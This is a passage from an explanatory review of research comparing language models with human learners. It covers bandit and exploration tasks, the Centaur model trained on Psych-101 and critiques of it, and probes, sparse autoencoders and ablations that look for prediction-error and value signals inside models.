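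The most recent evidence is on exploration. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 still settled early on one of two equal planets, and GPT-5 settled early on one of two assistants. However, some reasoning models explored as much as people or more in an easy bandit task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differed from people when they could choose what to learn.

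*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, alongside 100 people. The subjects rated the danger in a drone flight, a hospital case or an investment, and then decided how cautiously to act. The models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than people did. Sun and colleagues conclude that most models keep the same attitude across tasks, but the perfect agreement they report between the tasks' rankings of the models excludes Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking was only weakly related to the other two.

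None of these newer studies repeats the casino experiment or the transfer test for relative value. Coda-Forno and colleagues published CogBench's code, so other researchers could run the casino experiment and the horizon task on current models with the original prompts. They would need to add a habit term to CogBench's learning model, which lacks one, to tell whether any asymmetry they found was real.

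## Whether matching choices mean matching computation

Even if current models exactly reproduced the human results in the casino and horizon tasks, they might not reach their choices the way people do. Different processes can produce the same average choices, so a good fit does not identify the process. This problem affects both raw choice rates and fitted learning rates. In fitted learning rates, habit or a falling learning rate can be mistaken for asymmetric updating.

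### The same averages from different rules

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people. The subjects chose 100 times between two options and saw both payoffs after every choice. In the first task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point 90 percent of the time and took away 10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1 points. The second task reversed the signs, so the risky option usually took away 1 point but sometimes gave 10.

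People took the risky option 71 percent of the time in the first task and 28 percent in the second, as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. The models showed the same bias, taking the risky option 74 to 90 percent of the time in the first task and 14 to 49 percent in the second, depending on the model and on whether the history came as a running chat or as a full list in each prompt.

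At least two simple rules produce a rate close to the human 71 percent. Suppose one chooser picks whichever option paid more in the last round but makes a mistake one time in five. The risky option pays more in 90 percent of rounds, so this chooser takes it

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the time. Another chooser averages the last three rounds and makes no mistakes. It avoids the risky option only if one of those rounds brought the loss, so it takes the option 0.9³ = 73 percent of the time. The difference shows only after a loss, which the first chooser usually heeds for one round and the second for three.

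The models were closer to the first rule. They reacted strongly in the round after a rare outcome, but the effect had almost disappeared one round later. Across four tasks, they chose the option that had just paid more 78 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people.

People followed neither rule. Their sensitivity to a rare outcome was lowest three rounds after it, then rose again. Surprise also made them switch, both towards the risky option and away from it. After choosing the safe option, they switched to the risky one 48 percent of the time if it had just shown a gain and 58 percent if it had just shown the 10-point loss. A learner that only raises and lowers expected values would not switch to an option because it had done badly. Horowitz and Plonsky found neither pattern in the models.

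Results from another of their tasks conflict with the idea that models cling to their choices. In each round, exactly one of the two options gave a reward. In the chat format, both models always chose the option that had given the reward in the previous round, so they switched after every loss. A learner with the confirmation bias that Hayes and colleagues fitted would usually stay after a single loss, and newer models choosing between two planets rarely switched. The chat prompt may explain the difference, because the models read in its latest message that the other option would have given a larger reward. Both models in this task were also small, dated from 2024, and had to answer with a single letter.

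### A model trained on people's choices

Centaur is the best candidate for a real match because, unlike ordinary language models, it was trained specifically to match people in these tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, and *Nature* published the final version in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The training data, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text.

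Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B and left its weights unchanged. They added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. Where Llama multiplies its activations by a table of weights $W$, Centaur uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only 8 columns and $A$ only 8 rows. For a table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, this means training 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. In total, the adapters added 0.15 percent to the number of parameters. Training rewarded Centaur only for predicting the words that recorded a person's response, not for predicting instructions or payoffs.

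Binz and colleagues trained on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. They then tested on experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows their average scores, converted into the typical probability each model assigned to what a person did.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
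| New story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure (three slot machines) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain (logic questions) | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised psychological models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model. This is impressive because each task normally needs its own model, and Centaur covers them all.

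The tests on new experiments vary in difficulty. The carpet story has the same two-step structure as the spaceship tasks in the training data. Psych-101 has no three-machine bandits, but it has some with two machines and some with more than three. The psychological model was easy to beat on the three-machine bandit because it did little better than guessing, which would score 33 percent. The logic questions came from a law school admission test. If they kept that test's usual five answers, guessing evenly would score 20 percent, slightly more than Centaur did.

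### Predicting a person and playing alone

In all these tests, Centaur saw a real person's earlier choices and predicted the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this can make a model look better than it is. For example, a person might pick one machine for 55 rounds and then, after the payouts reverse, pick the other for 45. A rule that repeats the last choice 95 percent of the time gives this person's choices a typical probability of 92 percent. But when the rule generates its own choices, it switches about once every 20 rounds, regardless of reward.

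Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play on its own, with its own choices and their outcomes added to the prompt. In the first task, one machine won 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the two swapped. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but it adapted less to the swap when it played. In some runs it never switched away from the machine that had become worse. However, the choices it predicted came from a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner, so this comparison does not directly test how well it predicts people.

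The horizon task in Psych-101 allows a comparison with real participants. Centaur predicted the participants' choices about as well as a psychological model did. But when it played the task itself, its choices did not depend on the horizon or improve over the six free choices the way people's did.

This seems to contradict the Centaur preprint, in which Binz and colleagues found human levels of both reward and directed exploration on the same task. But Binz and colleagues compared a fitted information bonus, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often each subject chose the better machine at each horizon. A model's bonus could be as large as people's without increasing when more choices remain. If so, Centaur matches people's preference for the less familiar machine but not the planning that the task was designed to detect.

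### Removing information from the prompt

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took a different approach. They removed information that a participant would need and checked whether Centaur still predicted well. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, with three altered prompts:

- no instructions, but the full record of what the person saw, chose and earned
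- only the person's choices
- the full record, with the instructions replaced by an order always to output the letter J

Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or false ones. It beat them on two tasks when the prompt contained only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that it did significantly better with the intact prompt than with any altered one.

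The three results are not equally strong evidence. Even without the instructions, a reader could often work out the task from the rest of the record. The false order is a doubtful test for a system trained to predict people. The record shows someone who repeatedly does not press J, so the system is right to predict that this person will keep ignoring the order. The prompt with only the choices provides the strongest evidence. It contains no payoffs to learn from, so good predictions must rely on regularities in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu made a similar argument earlier in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

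The Centaur team does not appear to have published a reply. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team had not answered its questions by publication.

Other researchers have tested the shortcut argument more broadly. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and altered the prompts of 27 experiments for eight of them. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

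$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible responses and NLL is the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions. With two options, $\ln k$ is 0.69. If altering the prompt raised the NLL from 0.44 to 0.48, $R$ would be 0.84.

Oh and Gobet found the same average value after removing the instructions. When they kept the sentences but replaced their content with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape", $R$ fell to −0.12. It was −0.26 when little more than the choices remained. They conclude that the models depend on what the participants saw and were told, and that past choices are not enough.

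The negative values complicate this conclusion. A model that had only lost information could still guess evenly, which would give an $R$ of zero. Scores below zero mean the models made confident wrong predictions, probably in part because they had never seen such prompts in training. The experiment shows that these models normally use payoffs and stimuli, but they may need them less than the scores suggest. Training a new model on the stripped prompts would show how well past choices alone can predict people's behaviour.

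On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion, and all 14 models trained on Psych-101 beat the best untrained model. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 beat the best untrained model. Much of what the models learned from training therefore seems specific to the experiments in Psych-101, rather than something general about people.

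Even if Centaur predicted people's choices perfectly, researchers would not learn which steps people take to make them, because Centaur does not specify any. As *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out, Centaur's method does not require researchers to design a model of the mind. The Rescorla-Wagner model, by contrast, specifies each step, so it can be wrong about how people learn.

### Choosing what to learn

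Most experiments give the subject a goal, such as earning as much as possible. Gaia Molinaro and colleagues (March 2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let subjects choose their own goals and compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur.

The subjects played apprentices in an alchemy game with six potions. In each of 144 rounds, they named a potion to make, chose two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether they had succeeded. Knowing some recipes helped with others. Afterwards, they took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. Nobody had offered them a reward for learning the recipes, so the effort they put in was largely their own choice.

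People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, and their approaches varied widely. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or performed surprisingly poorly. Repeated runs of the same model varied little. Asking models to reason step by step or to act as a student participant helped only slightly, and replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words did not change the conclusions.

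Repeating a known recipe is a sensible way to succeed as often as possible, so the models may have interpreted the task differently from people rather than lacked curiosity. People may also have suspected they would be tested, since students often are. But Centaur's training should have taught it how participants tend to interpret such tasks, and it still failed to reproduce their behaviour and often needed several attempts to name a valid option.

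### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablations

Researchers study the process more directly by looking at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of these numbers for every word or word fragment.

A probe is a simple statistical model, usually a linear regression, that predicts some quantity from a language model's activations. If it can predict an option's expected value on new trials, the activations contain information about that value. But the prediction may work only because the activations contain something related, such as the last payoff, and the language model may not use the information to choose.

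A sparse autoencoder looks for units without being told what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping $z$ sparse, so each entry of $z$ tends to represent something more specific than a raw activation does. Researchers then search for entries that correlate with a quantity of interest. This search can mislead because, with 10,000 independent units and 100 trials, the best unit will correlate with a purely random quantity at about 0.4.

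In an ablation, researchers set a unit's activation to zero and rerun the task. If the model's choices change, the unit had a causal effect on them. The researchers then look at how the choices changed to judge whether the unit does what they think it does. If it encodes prediction errors, for example, disabling it should impair learning from outcomes but leave the model able to read the prompt and name an option.

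None of these methods involves people, so showing that a model shares an algorithm with humans would also require evidence that people compute the same quantity and use it in the same way.

### Prediction errors in Llama

The most direct evidence for a familiar learning algorithm comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal temporal difference learning in large language models*. They gave Llama 3 70B three simple learning tasks, including a version of the two-step task, and searched its activations for temporal-difference errors. These extend the ordinary prediction error to choices that lead to further choices:

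$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of choosing $a$ in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Suppose a spaceship gives no reward but lands on a planet where the best option is worth 0.8. If the discount is 0.9 and the learner valued the ship at 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the ship's value should rise. In an ordinary bandit, nothing follows the reward, so the middle term disappears and the formula becomes the usual prediction error.

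Demircan and colleagues found units in Llama that closely matched these errors, although the model was trained only to predict text. When they intervened on the units, the model's representations of errors and expected values changed. This is the best evidence so far that a language model's in-context learning resembles reinforcement learning internally, because it supports a causal role for the units as well as a correlation.

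Finding a unit for prediction errors inside a model is weaker evidence that the model learns as people do than that it computes those errors, because many different learners compute them. Godara's unbiased learner and a learner with Claude's lopsided rates would both contain such a unit. The two learners differ in how much they update after an error, and in whether that amount depends on the surprise being good or bad. Measuring this inside a model would come close to the test Schubert and colleagues proposed, which disables the units for negative errors.

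### Relative value in gemma-7b

Hayes and colleagues looked for units that tracked relative value in gemma-7b, the text-trained model whose relative value bias was strong when the prompt spelled out comparisons. They ran the transfer test 100 times and recorded the activations of the last layer's 3,072 units just before each answer. They then regressed each unit's activation on the differences in absolute and relative value between the available machines. The table shows how many units significantly tracked each difference.

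| Prompt | Units tracking relative value | Units tracking absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3% | 19% |
| Comparisons spelled out | 72% | 2% |

The shift is large, and it shows that the prompt changes more than the wording of the model's answer. But the last layer feeds directly into that answer, so many of its units may reflect the coming choice, or how strongly the model favours it. With the comparison prompt, that choice nearly always followed relative value, so units reflecting the choice could appear to track relative value too. The percentages also measure how many units passed a significance test, not how strongly they tracked each value.

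Hayes and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They did not alter any units, so the result is a correlation. It supports the view that the prompt determines how the model represents rewards, but it provides little evidence about whether people represent them in the same way. To test whether the model calculates relative value before choosing, researchers could look for it in earlier layers and remove it there.

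### Changing beliefs in gpt-oss-20b

Guiomar and colleagues used their fitted model of behaviour to predict the internal state of gpt-oss-20b. In the 15-round game described earlier, the evidence favours button C until around round 11, when it begins to favour A. The fitted model predicts that the internal state will move from C to A with extended reasoning but stay at C with little reasoning.

The researchers recorded activations in 50 games at each reasoning level. Probes could predict the button the model chose with an $R^2$ above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For each button, the researchers then averaged the activations from the rounds in which the model chose it, and measured how close the activations in the example game came to each average. With extended reasoning, the activations moved away from the average for C in round 12, were briefly near the average for B, and stayed near the average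 for A from round 14. With little reasoning, they stayed near the average for C throughout.

This matches the prediction, but it comes from only one game, and the researchers defined the reference points by choices instead of beliefs. Activations that only encode the next choice would follow the same path, because the fitted beliefs were inferred from choices. The researchers also took the activations from the last five word fragments of the written reasoning, where a model may already have stated its answer, so the probe could partly be decoding a sentence the model has just written.

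In a control test, probes trained at one reasoning level failed almost completely at the other, so even this one model does not seem to encode its choices the same way at both levels. Guiomar and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest interventions as a next step.

### Early and late layers in Llama

Pan and colleagues did intervene, to find out why Llama 3.1 70B relied on uncertainty in the element-combining game and almost ignored empowerment, the extent to which an element makes further combinations possible. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that the unit most correlated with uncertainty (0.73) was in layer 2 of 80, while the one most correlated with empowerment (0.55) was in layer 72. The unit that best predicted choices was in layer 1. They conclude that the model "thinks too fast", choosing before it has processed empowerment.

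The order of the layers does not show that the model chooses before it computes empowerment. In the paper's formula, an element's uncertainty depends on how often the player has used it, so an early unit could track uncertainty by counting how often a word has appeared in the prompt. Empowerment depends on what an element means and what it might combine with, which plausibly takes more layers to compute. A unit in layer 1 can also predict choices without causing them, since the model tends to choose rarely used elements. The answer comes from the final layer, so information from layer 72 can still affect it.

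Disabling the empowerment unit made the model rely on empowerment even less, which suggests that the unit has a causal role. But the model already gave empowerment a weight close to zero, and disabling unrelated units in the same layer would show how specific the effect is. Disabling the uncertainty unit made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few to analyse. If that unit were used only for exploration, the model should still have been able to name two elements from its list. The unit must therefore do something more basic, perhaps helping the model keep track of what is in the prompt.

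Strengthening or weakening either unit also made the model play worse. If a weak signal alone explained the low empowerment, strengthening it should have helped. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of the "fast thinking" is still unclear.

### Comparing activations with brains

None of these four studies recorded brain activity. In the Centaur preprint, Binz and colleagues tried to predict activity in each brain region from a language model's activations, using scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every layer they examined, and much better than the quantities in a traditional learning model. Training on people's choices had therefore also made the activations more useful for predicting it.

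A language model's ability to predict brain activity is evidence that the two share information, but it does not establish that they share an algorithm. The brain and the model both receive the same rewards and choices, so anything that keeps a good record of them will predict some of the brain's activity. The regression can also combine thousands of numbers from a language model, but only a few from a learning model. The comparison would be a better test of a shared algorithm if researchers restricted it to a single quantity, such as the prediction errors found in Llama, and to trials on which rival learning rules predict different errors.
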